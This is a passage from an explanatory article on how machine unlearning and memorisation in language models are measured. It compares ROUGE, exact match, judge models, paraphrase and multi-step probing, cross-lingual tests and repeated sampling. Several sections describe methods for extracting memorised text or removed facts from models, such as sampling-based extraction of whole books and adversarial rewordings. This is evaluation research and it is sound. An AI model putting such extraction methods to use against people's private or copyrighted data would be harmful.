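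In the human study, Singh and colleagues showed the evaluators the judge's verdict and asked whether it was correct, instead of having them grade the answers blind. People tend to go along with a suggested answer, so the study probably overstates the judge's accuracy. The bias may be small here, because there is little room for opinion about whether a response names Bridget Bishop as the first person executed at Salem. All six evaluators agreed on 96.7 per cent of the responses, and any two of them agreed 97.8 per cent of the time on average, but these figures measure agreement among the evaluators, not the judge's accuracy.

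### The same ROUGE score with three times the knowledge

TOFU's full-sentence answers are prone to the Marseille problem, so Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to grade them by multiple choice. GPT-4o was given the unlearned model's answer and several candidates: the true answer, the retain model's answer and some deliberately wrong ones. It had to pick the candidate whose facts were closest to those in the unlearned model's answer. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B after attempts to remove a tenth of the authors in TOFU with various methods. The retain model's ROUGE-L was 0.39.

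| Model | ROUGE-L on the forget set | GPT-4o picked the true answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.99 | 97% |
| GradDiff | 0.45 | 51% |
| UNDIAL | 0.41 | 54% |
| MSA | 0.40 | 18% |
| NPO | 0.36 | 25% |
| RMU | 0.19 | 14% |

UNDIAL and MSA have almost the same ROUGE-L, and both count as successful by that measure because they score within 0.02 of the retain model. But GPT-4o matched UNDIAL's answers to the truth three times as often as MSA's. On another model, OLMo 2 7B, UNDIAL again came within 0.02 of the retain model's ROUGE-L, but GPT-4o matched 52 per cent of UNDIAL's answers to the truth.

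ROUGE-L easily separates the untreated model from the rest, and it puts RMU, which often refuses to answer, at the bottom. It fails in the middle of the range, because a model that knows none of the facts scores about 0.4 from the sentence template alone, and a model that knows many of them can score the same if it words its answers differently.

The right-hand column may overstate the share of correct answers. GPT-4o could reject all the candidates only if the answer was incoherent or unrelated to all of them, so it may have matched some vague answers to the true one. MSA is also Rezaei and colleagues' own method. It uses an earlier copy of the model to estimate how the forget set changed the weights, then subtracts that change. The difference between 18 and 54 per cent is probably too large for either point to explain fully.

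### Does the choice of score change which method wins?

Singh and colleagues report that replacing ROUGE with a judge changes the ranking of six methods on RWKU, the benchmark about famous people, but the changes are small. On the fill-in-the-blank questions, a tie for third place breaks. On the direct questions, the top two methods swap places, but their ROUGE scores were only 0.2 points apart out of 100.

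That comparison also changed two things at once. The ROUGE scores came from the original questions, whereas the judge counted a fact as remembered if the model got it right under any of several rewordings. For four of the methods, Singh and colleagues also report what the judge found on the original questions, which allows a fairer comparison. These are the results for direct questions:

| Method | ROUGE, original questions | Judge, original questions | Judge, any rewording |
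|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 34.6 | 40.5% | 68.7% |
| NPO | 22.3 | 24.4% | 50.4% |
| DPO | 19.6 | 28.2% | 42.0% |
| GradDiff | 1.6 | 0% | 22.1% |

DPO trains the model to prefer a substitute reply over the true answer, while NPO trains it only to avoid the true answer. DPO is better at making the model forget according to ROUGE, but NPO is better according to the judge. However, the percentages imply a test of 131 questions, so the judge's ranking depends on a difference of five answers.

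For three of the methods, the judge's figure on the original questions is 2 to 9 points higher than the ROUGE score. This gap is only a rough guide to the number of misgraded answers, because an average ROUGE score and a percentage of correct answers are different quantities. Rewording the questions adds another 14 to 28 points, so most of the rise from the ROUGE scores to the last column comes from rewording rather than better grading.

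### Correct grades on questions that don't belong

An overlap score can be correct for an answer and still mislead if the question should not be in the test. Suppose the forget set contains a Harry Potter novel, the retain set contains a fan wiki about the series, and both state that Harry attends Hogwarts. A model that has perfectly unlearned the novel should still know this from the wiki, but a benchmark that includes the question will count the right answer as a failure to forget.

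Jiang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *From Chaos to Clarity*, looked for such overlaps in MUSE. Their system, LUCID, uses a language model to convert the forget and retain sets into simple facts, each made up of two entities and a relation between them. It deletes the facts that appear in both sets, then generates about four questions about each remaining fact. Roughly a third of the forget set's facts also appeared in the retain set.

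On MUSE's news articles, deleting the shared facts lowered the average ROUGE scores of four unlearned models from 0.24–0.28 to 0.20–0.22. The redundant questions had raised ROUGE by 19.7 to 26.1 per cent, depending on the method. The abstract's phrase "from 19.7% to 26.1%" refers to the range of these increases, but is easy to misread as a pair of scores.

Jiang and colleagues' results suggest that redundancy makes unlearning look less effective than it is, although they conclude the opposite. A higher ROUGE score on the forget set makes a method look worse, and one method's answers contained every word of the reference, in order, on about 24 per cent of the redundant questions and 7 per cent of the rest.

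### Exact match and sudden abilities

Exact match has a longer record of rejecting correct answers. In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023), Ehsan Kamalloo and colleagues checked several systems' answers to a sample of general-knowledge questions by hand. InstructGPT, an early chat-style model, scored nearly 60 percentage points higher when people marked its answers than it did under exact match. Exact match partly measured familiarity with the benchmark's format, so older systems, whose developers had trained them to give short answers in that format, gained much less.

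Research on hallucination, where a model states something false as fact, has a similar problem. To test a hallucination detector, researchers need to know which answers are false, and many have used a ROUGE cut-off to decide. Denis Janiak and colleagues reported in *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) that the measured performance of some established detectors fell by as much as 46 per cent when a judge model labelled the answers instead.

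Exact match can also make gradual change look sudden. Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that all $n$ tokens are right is $p^n$. For a 20-token answer:

| Accuracy per token | Whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

As a developer trained larger and larger models, each slightly more accurate per token, exact match would stay near zero for a long time and then rise sharply. Unlearning can produce the same effect in reverse. For 20-token answers with independent errors, a method that lowers accuracy per token from 99 to 90 per cent cuts exact match from 82 to 12 per cent. This looks like near-total forgetting, even though the model still gets nine in ten tokens right.

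Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo used this argument in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). Other researchers had reported that abilities such as multi-digit arithmetic appear abruptly once models reach a certain size. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3 models' arithmetic by the number of edits needed to correct each answer, performance improved much more smoothly with model size.

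There are two good replies. Jason Wei, who had helped to popularise the idea of emergent abilities, pointed out that for some tasks exact match measures what people care about. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a model that goes from never getting sums right to usually getting them right has become useful for arithmetic. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found in 2024 that some abilities still appear abruptly under smoother scores, once a model's training loss falls below a certain level, so exact match can account for some jumps but not all of them.

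Even if the jumps are real, the arithmetic matters for the capability claim. A model that scores 1 per cent on exact match may be hopeless at the task, or a modest improvement in its per-token accuracy may be enough for it to succeed a third of the time. A developer needs to know which is true before relying on the low score to call the model safe.

### Judge models make mistakes too

A judge model can accept "73 seconds" and reject Marseille, so it fixes the most obvious faults of overlap scores. But judge models are still less common than ROUGE. Qiu and colleagues list nearly fifty unlearning papers that use ROUGE, 14 that use a judge model, and only four that use human graders.

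Rezaei and colleagues checked 200 of GPT-4o's choices by hand and agreed with 96 per cent of them. All 200 involved answers from a model unlearned with NPO, so the rate may differ for other methods. Even a 4 per cent error rate can mislead when a model remembers almost none of the answers. If it has forgotten all 400 answers in a test and the judge wrongly passes 4 per cent of its replies, it will appear to remember 16.

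Asking each question many times makes this worse. If a judge wrongly passes 1 per cent of answers, and a single pass among 30 attempts counts as remembering, then $1 - 0.99^{30}$, or 26 per cent, of fully forgotten facts would count as remembered. This assumes the errors are independent, which they probably aren't. Singh and colleagues used about 30 attempts per question, and their judge passed none of the answers from their best model, so its rate of false passes there must have been very low. But that model mostly repeated "No idea", which is very easy to grade.

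In 2023, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues had language models judge which of two chatbot replies was better, and found that the models tended to favour longer replies, replies in a particular position, and sometimes their own. These biases matter more when a judge chooses among candidates than when it has a reference answer and gives a yes-or-no verdict, as in Singh and colleagues' setup. Rezaei and colleagues told GPT-4o to break ties by picking the first candidate, so the order could affect the result.

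Singh and colleagues found that rewording the judge's instructions left their results unchanged, and that replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash with a newer Gemini model changed them by at most one point. But two models from the same company may well make the same mistakes, so a judge from another developer, or blind human grading, would have been a stronger check.

A judge can't tell whether a correct answer came from knowledge or a lucky guess. Many TOFU questions need only a yes or a no, such as whether an author's books are available in other languages. A model with no information about the author can get these right half the time by guessing, and the judge will rightly mark those answers correct. Fixing this requires questions that are harder to guess or a comparison with the retain model.

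Singh and colleagues cut some of their comparisons of general response quality from 300 samples to 100 because the judge was expensive to run. On RWKU they also dropped 1.5 per cent of samples because the request failed or the judge replied with something other than yes or no. Their judge was a preview version of a commercial model, which its developer can change or withdraw. Anyone can rerun ROUGE on saved outputs years later if the paper reports the program and settings used.

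### Checking names and meaning instead

Some researchers have tried to keep the grading automatic but ignore the filler. The simplest way is to check whether the answer contains a keyword. Qiu and colleagues report that this works well on TOFU, where the key part of many answers is one name. However, a keyword check would still pass an answer that gives both the right name and a wrong one, such as "Lisbon or Warsaw".

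*ReLearn* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of why the filler matters. An unlearned model was asked for an invented person's email address. The reference was a full sentence ending in isabella.marquez@futuramail.es. The model replied with only isabella.marquez@futuromail.es, which has one letter wrong, and got a ROUGE-L of 0.09. That low score is arguably right for the output claim, because a message to that address would not reach her, but it is clearly wrong for the knowledge claim, because the model would not get that close by chance.

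Xu and colleagues' alternative combines two scores. The entity coverage score compares only the names, numbers and other key items that a language model picks out of each text. The entailment score comes from a smaller model, trained on pairs of sentences, that classifies one text as implying the other, contradicting it, or doing neither. They count an answer as forgotten if its entity coverage is below 0.3 or if it contradicts the reference.

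Such errors can reverse a ranking of unlearning methods. On TOFU, a version of NPO had a ROUGE-L of 0.24 on the forget set and ReLearn, Xu and colleagues' own method, had 0.28, so NPO appeared to have forgotten slightly more. By the new measure, NPO had forgotten 68 per cent of the answers and ReLearn 85 per cent. This is weaker evidence than an independent test would be, because Xu and colleagues designed both ReLearn and the measure, and chose the 0.3 threshold.

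The measure may also miss the leak that motivated it. An entailment model could reasonably label two different email addresses as contradictory, and the answer would then count as forgotten. Broken models can also score 100 per cent for forgetting, as did models trained with one version of gradient ascent, which produced the word "at" 128 times in reply to the email question. Xu and colleagues therefore report fluency and relevance separately.

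Jiang and colleagues asked the original model, before any unlearning, 69,609 questions about MUSE's news articles. Only 7 per cent of its answers had a ROUGE recall of 1, but 34 per cent passed an entailment test. On MUSE's own, much smaller set of news questions, more answers passed on ROUGE (33) than on entailment (19). A likely reason is that many of MUSE's reference answers are a single word, which a model's answer can easily contain without implying the right thing.

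Neither score can be assumed to be correct here. Jiang and colleagues checked a sample of their generated questions by hand and found that the reference answers matched the source text 91 per cent of the time for news and 84 per cent for books. No grading method can correct for a wrong reference answer. The study also did not have people check which score was right when the two disagreed.

One result suggests that an entailment test can be badly wrong. On MUSE's questions about the Harry Potter books, 15 of the original model's answers passed the test. After unlearning with a version of NPO, 34 passed, but none of the model's answers passed on ROUGE. The entailment model probably misclassified damaged text, although unlearning may instead have exposed knowledge that the original model had failed to express. Reading the 34 answers could settle the question, which is a good reason for papers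 to publish their models' outputs along with the scores.

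## Does the information come out when the question is changed?

Even when a judge model marks answers correctly, the tested model may give the right answer only for some wordings of the question. An unlearned model might reply "No idea" when asked where an author was born, then name the city when asked to complete the sentence "The author's birthplace is". Researchers can check for this by changing only the prompt.

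### Fifteen wordings of every question

Singh and colleagues count a fact as forgotten only if the model fails every version of the question. For each of their 100 questions about lesser-known historical events, three small language models wrote five paraphrases each. The researchers then made a second copy of each paraphrase that began with three questions from the retain set and their correct answers. These examples encourage the model to answer instead of refusing. A judge model marked the answers.

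With $N$ facts and $k$ versions of each question, let $I_{ij}$ be 1 if the model answers version $j$ of question $i$ correctly, and 0 otherwise. The score is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\max_{1\le j\le k} I_{ij}$$

Singh and colleagues call this worst-case accuracy, because it uses the worst result for someone who wants the fact gone. Adding versions can raise the score but never lower it, so a score from 30 versions is not comparable with one from 10.

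Worst-case scoring raised accuracy on the forget set by 31 points for the original Llama model and by up to 43 points for unlearned versions of it, compared with asking each question once. On RWKU's direct questions, with nine paraphrases, it raised accuracy by 17 points for the original model and by 6 to 28 points for the unlearned ones. Singh and colleagues report these increases as percentages, but the RWKU figures are clearly percentage points (the original model went from 61.1 to 78.6 per cent), and the others almost certainly are too.

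The original models' results are useful because nobody had tried to make them forget anything. If the 31 is in percentage points, the Llama model answered about 45 of the 100 questions as first worded, and 76 in at least one version. The first wording missed 31 of the 76 facts it could state, or 41 per cent. On RWKU, the first wording missed 22 per cent of the facts the original model could state. After unlearning, that share was 33 per cent with DPO, 41 per cent with gradient ascent, 52 per cent with NPO, and 100 per cent with GradDiff.

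These shares estimate how often a model that holds a fact will fail the test. If a model unlearned with NPO had an even chance of still holding a fact, one failed question would lower that chance only to about one in three.

The rise of 43 points came from RMU after a short unlearning run that used only the original wording of each question. Singh and colleagues trained for longer in their main experiment and included five paraphrases of each question, and RMU's worst-case accuracy was 12 per cent. Leaving aside gradient ascent, which ruined the model, three other methods scored 2 per cent or less. Methods can therefore pass the test, and more thorough training may greatly improve one that does badly after a short run.

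Singh and colleagues also tried fill-in-the-blank versions of the questions and versions that gave the first few letters of the answer, such as "Per" for the volcano Perboewatan, but neither raised any model's score by more than one point. *Learning What to Forget* has since adopted the same approach of paraphrases, a judge and worst-case scoring.

Doshi and Stickland had earlier reported similar effects in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024). Rephrasing a question, or putting five solved examples before it, could raise an unlearned model's accuracy more than tenfold. But a ratio like this depends heavily on the starting accuracy, and unlearning had made the models give nonsensical answers to harmful questions. On a test with four options, a model that goes from nonsense to random guessing might rise from 2 to 25 per cent without recovering any information.

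### Thirty guesses

Worst-case scoring also raises the scores of models that know nothing, because more attempts make a lucky guess more likely, just as they make a judge's mistake more likely. A model that guesses independently each time has a 97 per cent chance of getting a yes-or-no question right at least once in five attempts. This problem is one reason Singh and colleagues wrote new questions about dates, names and places instead of using TOFU.

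A model could still guess the answers to some of those questions. One example is "Who was the first person executed in the Salem witch trials?" About twenty people were executed, so a model that remembers their names but not the order has roughly a one in twenty chance of guessing correctly. If it picked a name independently at random in each of 30 attempts, it would be right at least once 79 per cent of the time. Real models tend to repeat the same guess, so the true figure is surely lower, but it has to be measured.

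The best way to measure how often a model would answer correctly without the forget set is to give the same test to a retain model, which was never trained on that set. If an unlearned model scores 30 per cent under worst-case scoring and the retain model scores 28, the unlearned model has very little left that it could only have got from the forget set. This works on TOFU but not for Singh and colleagues' facts, which the models learned in their original training. A reasonable substitute would be to ask similar questions about events after the model's training data ends, and see how often 30 attempts produce a correct answer.

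The best methods produce models that mostly refuse to answer or repeat a single word. Because these models rarely guess, their near-zero scores do not show that a guess would rarely be correct by luck.

Reporting how many versions of each question succeeded would also help, because worst-case scoring treats a fact that appears in one answer the same as a fact that appears in all of them. A lucky guess will usually appear in one or two of 30 answers, while a well-memorized fact should appear in many. The number also matters for the output claim, since a fact that the model gives in response to every wording will reach far more users than one it gives only in response to a single odd paraphrase.

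Singh and colleagues report that their test finds more information than RWKU's adversarial prompts, which are designed to get round unlearning. The original model scored 78.6 per cent on their versions of the direct questions and 63.8 per cent on the adversarial prompts. The first figure gives the model credit if any version of a question works, but the second is an average over prompts, so scoring RWKU's prompts in the same way as the first might close much of the gap.

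### Who wrote the book about Jack Torrance?

In *The Unlearning Mirage*, Shah, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked questions that a model can answer only by combining facts, rather than rewording questions about a single fact. They first questioned the original model about a person, such as Stephen King, and used a language model to break its answers into simple facts, such as "Stephen King wrote *The Shining*". They then did the same for the new names that came up, to build a network of connected facts.

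They generated questions from this network that take different numbers of steps to answer. "Who wrote *The Shining*?" takes one step. "Who wrote the book whose protagonist was Jack Torrance?" takes two, from the character to the book and from the book to its author. They aimed to ask only questions that the original model could answer. The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on questions about people from RWKU.

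| Model | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.6% | 97.2% | 84.1% |
| Average of 12 unlearning methods | 20.1% | 27.0% | 33.9% |
| ULD (lowest accuracy) | 11.2% | 18.7% | 28.1% |
| Task vectors (highest accuracy) | 28.3% | 44.5% | 54.1% |

Longer questions were harder for the original model but easier for the unlearned models, whichever of the 12 methods was used. The unlearned models kept about a fifth of the original model's accuracy on one-step questions and two fifths on three-step questions.

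Shah and colleagues suggest that direct and multi-step questions depend on different layers of the model, and that unlearning mostly disrupts the layers used for direct ones. They also found that facts further from the person survived unlearning better, with the models retaining 61.7 per cent of facts one step away and 67.7 per cent of facts two steps away. If some of the longer questions end in one of these more distant facts, or in an easily guessed answer such as a country, that alone could explain why accuracy rises with length. A retain model would help to separate these explanations, but the study did not include one.

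Changing names made less difference. When Shah and colleagues replaced a name in the middle of a two-step question with an alias, average accuracy rose from 27.0 to 29.4 per cent, with an increase for every method. Prompting the models to work through the question step by step had almost no effect.

The new test ranked the methods in nearly the same order as RWKU's existing measures, with a rank correlation of 0.87. Direct questions may therefore be good enough for choosing an unlearning method, even if they badly underestimate how much information it fails to remove.

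### Algebra and a stray virus protein

A direct question can fail because unlearning has taught the model to react to particular words. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) tested for this in the BLUR benchmark by putting words from the forget set into harmless questions. In one multiple-choice algebra question, they replaced a wrong option with "Mpro", the name of a viral protein that appears in the biology texts the model was supposed to forget. The correct answer was still 4, but some unlearning methods made models answer questions like this wrongly or at random.

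They also joined pairs of questions into one prompt. A typical pair asked what Harry Potter sees in the Mirror of Erised, then asked about a kingdom in *His Dark Materials*, a different series of novels. When asked both questions, the unlearned models gave much less of the information they were supposed to keep than when asked only the second.

A model that gets algebra wrong because the question contains a stray biological term still knows algebra. Particular words in a question could also cause a wrong answer about Harry Potter. If so, a question that avoids those words might still get the right answer.

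### Asking in another language

Translation changes every word of the question. It also creates a problem for overlap scores, because a correct answer may share no words with the reference. For example, Warsaw is "Varsovia" in Spanish.

*Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) covers 174 combinations of language and script. When the researchers removed information through one language, fewer than 20 per cent of the other routes to it closed as fully as the targeted one. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports that forgetting tends to carry over between closely related languages and can weaken a lot across different scripts. It can also carry over better in one direction, so unlearning in Spanish might affect Hindi differently from how unlearning in Hindi affects Spanish.

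*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) helps explain why forgetting carries over between languages. The researchers asked questions in one language but told the model to reply in the language in which it had learned the facts. Accuracy rose by a large amount, so the model had evidently understood the question and found the fact, but could not express the answer in the language of the question. Pairs of languages with larger gains in this test also tended to lose more together during unlearning (correlation 0.50). This suggests that languages partly share an internal store of facts, and that damaging it through one language damages it for others.

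The same experiment shows how a model can score low without any unlearning. It may know a fact but fail to state it only because it writes poorly in the language of the test.

*Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) compares exact match with a score based on meaning. Many of the target facts looked almost completely inaccessible under exact match, but the meaning-based score still showed clear signs of them in the answers. None of the six unlearning methods could reliably control in which languages a model lost a fact.

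### Fan fiction and invented sentences

In *The Erasure Illusion*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that a model that has forgotten a novel should also get worse at predicting fan fiction based on it, if the purpose is to remove everything the model learned from the book. They fine-tuned a Llama model on 12 fantasy novels and fan fiction about them, then made it unlearn one of the novels, which had come out after the model's original training. By a standard measure, the less a fan fiction sentence resembled sentences in the novel, the less the model appeared to have forgotten it.

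This is weak evidence that the model retained the novel. The model had also trained on the fan fiction, which the unlearning did not target, so it could have reproduced the fan fiction directly.

Their main experiment avoids this problem by using new sentences. They fine-tuned a copy of each model on the forget set and generated sentences that became more probable as a result, which suggests that the sentences are related to the forget set. They also pushed the sentences away from the originals in the model's internal representation and discarded any that weren't fluent. Then they applied seven measures of forgetting to the original sentences and to 100 of the new ones. They reasoned that a measure that tracked knowledge instead of wording should give similar results for both.

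They did this for 18 unlearned models, which gave 126 comparisons. In 77 of them (61.1 per cent), the averages for the two sets differed by more than half a standard deviation. The new sentences looked less forgotten in 68 of these cases and more forgotten in the other nine. Differences this large were most common for the novel (38 of 42 comparisons) and least common for a set of toxic comments (17 of 42).

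Most of the seven measures use probabilities or internal states. The one closest to an overlap score searches for a prompt that makes the model reproduce a sentence, then counts the matching tokens. Its results for the original and new sentences differed by more than the threshold for 16 of the 18 models, and the new sentences looked less forgotten every time.

However, some sentences are easier to produce than others, even for a model that was not trained on the book. Any model trained on enough fantasy will seem to remember a fairly generic sentence about a wizard entering a tower. Jia and colleagues did not compare their results with a retain model, on the grounds that retraining a large model is too expensive. For the novel, the comparison would have been practical, because they had added the book by fine-tuning and could have fine-tuned another copy without it. The results show that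 the measures depend heavily on which sentences someone tests, but not how much of the difference comes from knowledge of the book.

### Facts that follow from other facts

Some information can be recovered even if the model never states it. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that has forgotten that Mount Fuji is a volcano. If the model retains the facts that Mount Fuji has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters, anyone can infer that the mountain is a volcano.

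To measure this, they chose 200 facts that each of two models held confidently, and used five methods to unlearn them. They then asked the unlearned model about related facts, with "Yes", "No" and "Unknown" as the options, and kept those it answered "Yes" to with enough confidence. These facts could form chains of up to three links between the two things in the unlearned fact. OpenAI's o4-mini, instructed to use only the remaining facts, rated from 0 to 5 how surely the unlearned fact followed from them.

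Let $f(G)$ be the rating based on what the original model affirmed, and $f(G')$ the rating based on what the unlearned model affirmed. The effectiveness of unlearning is the average over all target facts of

$$\frac{f(G)-f(G')}{f(G)}$$

A value of 1 means o4-mini could no longer infer any of the facts, and 0 means unlearning made no difference. For comparison, Wei and colleagues computed the same measure using only the model's direct answer about the target fact.

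One fact targeted for unlearning was that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. After unlearning, the model was no longer confident of this, but it still answered that the firm is known for Brookfield Office Properties and that Brookfield Office Properties owns Brookfield Place. From those two facts, o4-mini could infer the missing one, though only as a good guess, since a company can own buildings that its best-known architects did not design.

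Across 40 combinations of model, method and training format, unlearning effectiveness usually fell by at least 20 per cent once o4-mini could use the related facts, and in more than half it fell by over 30 per cent. Many of the largest percentage falls came from methods that had barely worked. For example, a drop from 0.027 to 0.007 is a fall of 74 per cent. In the 12 combinations where the direct measure was at least 0.5, the fall ranged from 2 to 31 per cent. Inference from related facts therefore modestly weakens successful unlearning but does not usually undo it.

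It is debatable whether an inference like this counts as a failure to forget. A model trained on everything about Brookfield except who designed the building would have learned the same two related facts, and o4-mini could make the same inference from them. For the training claim about behaviour, unlearning has succeeded if the unlearned model reveals no more than a retain model would. But the knowledge claim would be false of both models, because someone could recover the information from the facts stored in their weights.

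Which claim matters depends on why someone wants the information removed. Jia and colleagues distinguish between removing the influence of particular data, which they associate with privacy, and removing everything a model could learn from that data, which they associate with copyright and safety. Even for privacy, removing the data's influence may not be enough. A person who asks a company to delete their address will not be satisfied if the model can still give the street and describe the house.

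Preventing the inference also means removing some related facts, which a developer may want to keep. Wei and colleagues found that methods which preserved other neighbouring facts generally preserved the supporting facts too. One version of NPO was an encouraging exception. It left the Llama model's answers unchanged on 94 per cent of the neighbouring facts they tested, while preserving only 6 per cent of the supporting facts.

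This objection applies less to multi-step questions about a person, because the goal in RWKU is to remove all of the model's knowledge about that person. Getting from Jack Torrance to Stephen King requires at least one fact about King, and unlearning was supposed to remove all such facts.

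## How much do a single answer and exact matching hide?

Even with the same question and model, the score depends on how the evaluator draws an answer from the model's probabilities and how closely that answer has to match the reference. Evaluators usually use greedy decoding and exact matching. Greedy decoding gives only one of the many answers a model could produce, and exact matching can mark that answer wrong because it differs from the reference by a comma.

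### The probability of a passage

When a model samples its output, it reproduces a passage only if it draws the right token at every step. The probability of this is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens, each computed with the true text before it. For a prefix $x$ and a continuation of $T$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$,

$$p = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

If a model gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 0.9, the probability of the whole sequence is only $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5 per cent. It is about 60 per cent at 0.99 per token and about 1 in 70,000 at 0.8.

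The evaluator does not have to sample anything to find $p$, because one pass of the model over the true text gives all the token probabilities. The chance that $n$ independent attempts all fail is $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

| Chance per attempt | Attempts for an even chance of success | Attempts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 16.2% | 4 | 17 |
| 0.5% | 139 | 598 |
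| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 |

A 0.1 per cent chance is small for one user, but if a million people sent the same prompt to a popular service, about a thousand of them would get the passage.

Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues proposed this measure in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) and gave an example of what greedy decoding misses. They prompted Pythia 12B, a public research model, with the first 50 tokens of a passage from its training data. Greedy decoding got the next 36 tokens right. The correct 37th token was only the model's second choice, so greedy decoding picked a different one and the rest of the answer diverged from the passage. Given the correct 37th token, the model's first choice would have been right for all 13 remaining tokens. The standard extraction test counts this passage as a failure, but the model produces it 16.2 per cent of the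 time when it samples from its 40 most probable tokens at each step.

They also tested 10,000 emails from Enron, the collapsed energy company, which were in Pythia's training data. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3 per cent of them from the 2.8-billion-parameter model, while unlimited sampling could extract 9.04 per cent. Some of that difference may be luck, because a model that makes enough attempts will eventually print emails it has never seen. But in a control set of 10,000 emails from outside the training data, almost none had even a 10 per cent chance of appearing when the model made 50,000 attempts at each.

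Greedy decoding can also make copying look more common than it is for users. It reproduces a passage whenever each correct token is the most probable one, even if each has a probability of only 0.5. At that probability, sampling would produce a 50-token passage about once in $10^{15}$ attempts. On the Enron emails, the share of emails with an even chance of appearing approached the greedy rate only after about 17 attempts per email.

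The choice between greedy decoding and sampling can reverse a comparison between models. Hayes and colleagues found that Pythia 1B looked more prone to copying than the similar GPT-Neo 1.3B under greedy decoding, but less prone under sampling, no matter how many attempts they allowed.

### Two hundred books

Cooper and colleagues used the same probabilities to measure how much of a whole book a model has memorised. They tested 14 models with public weights on 200 books from Books3. For each book, they computed the probability that a model given 50 tokens would produce exactly the next 50, then moved forward ten characters and repeated the test until they reached the end. *The Great Gatsby* required about 27,000 of these tests.

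A passage counted as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1 per cent. This threshold is stricter than it sounds, since it requires an average probability (geometric mean) of about 87 per cent per token. The controls were the 2025 novel and Phi 4, a Microsoft model that did not train on whole copyrighted books. The only passages Phi 4 produced from a book in Books3 were widely copied ones, such as verses from the King James Bible.

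Most of the models had not memorised most of the books by this measure. The table shows how much memorisation varied among three models trained on Books3. Each figure is the share of the book's characters in at least one passage with the given probability or higher. *Sandman Slim* is a novel by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff in the case against Meta.

| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
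|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* (first book) | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* (first book) | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* (first book) | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

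An average over random passages hides how much memorisation varies between books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6 per cent of passages drawn at random from Books3, but essentially all of George Orwell's *1984*. An author therefore can't use the averages that developers publish to find out how much of a particular book a model has memorised.

Prompt length also mattered. Cooper and colleagues could extract about 12.5 per cent of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts, and nearly 80 per cent with 800-token prompts.

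All these figures are for short passages, each prompted with the book's own text. To see whether the model could produce a whole book, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B only the start of the first Harry Potter novel, "Mr. and Mrs. D", and let it continue from its own output. They used beam search, which keeps several probable continuations at each step (eight here) and picks the most probable one at the end. When the model stopped at the end of a chapter, the program inserted the next chapter heading. This produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity of 0.992 on a scale where 1 means identical. Most differences were in formatting, though the model occasionally skipped a one-line paragraph.

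The judge in *Kadrey* wrote that Llama would not produce more than 50 words of any of the plaintiffs' books. This is compatible with the Harry Potter result, because the books, the models and the methods all differed. J. K. Rowling was not a plaintiff, and *Sandman Slim*, a plaintiff's book, had barely any extractable text in any of the 14 models. Cooper and colleagues tested only models that continue a text, whereas Meta had post-trained Llama to avoid reproducing memorized text. The experts in the case reported text that they got Llama to print, while most of Cooper and colleagues' results are computed probabilities.

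Given long enough prompts, Llama 3.1 70B could supply most of *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Ta-Nehisi Coates, one of the plaintiffs, although the plaintiffs' own expert had testified that Llama could not reproduce any significant percentage of their books. A reader would already need a copy of the book to write those prompts, so the finding matters less for the judge's reasoning about lost sales than for whether the model itself contains a copy.

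In January 2026, Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues reported extracting text from books from commercial systems as well.

### Asking an unlearned model 128 times

Sampling matters for unlearning because a method may only push the right answer from first place to second. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measured how much comes out when someone asks the same question repeatedly. If $S_1, \dots, S_k$ are the scores of $k$ independently sampled answers, then

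$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{1\le j\le k} S_j\Big]$$

This is the expected score of the most revealing of $k$ answers. The score can be ROUGE, a judge model's verdict or any other measure between 0 and 1. To estimate it, the researchers sampled 200 answers to each question and averaged the highest score from every set of $k$ answers.

On TOFU, each answer scores 1 or 0 on an entailment test, so leak@k is the expected share of questions that the model answers correctly at least once in $k$ tries. The table gives results for Llama 3.2 1B after attempts to make it forget a tenth of TOFU's fictional authors.

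| Model | 1 answer | 8 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.886 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.745 |
| Retain model | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.622 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.552 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.041 |

The NPO model answered about three quarters of the questions correctly at least once in 128 attempts. The retain model, which never saw the facts, did so for 62 per cent, presumably through lucky guesses and mistakes by the entailment model. The NPO model's score alone therefore doesn't show that unlearning failed.

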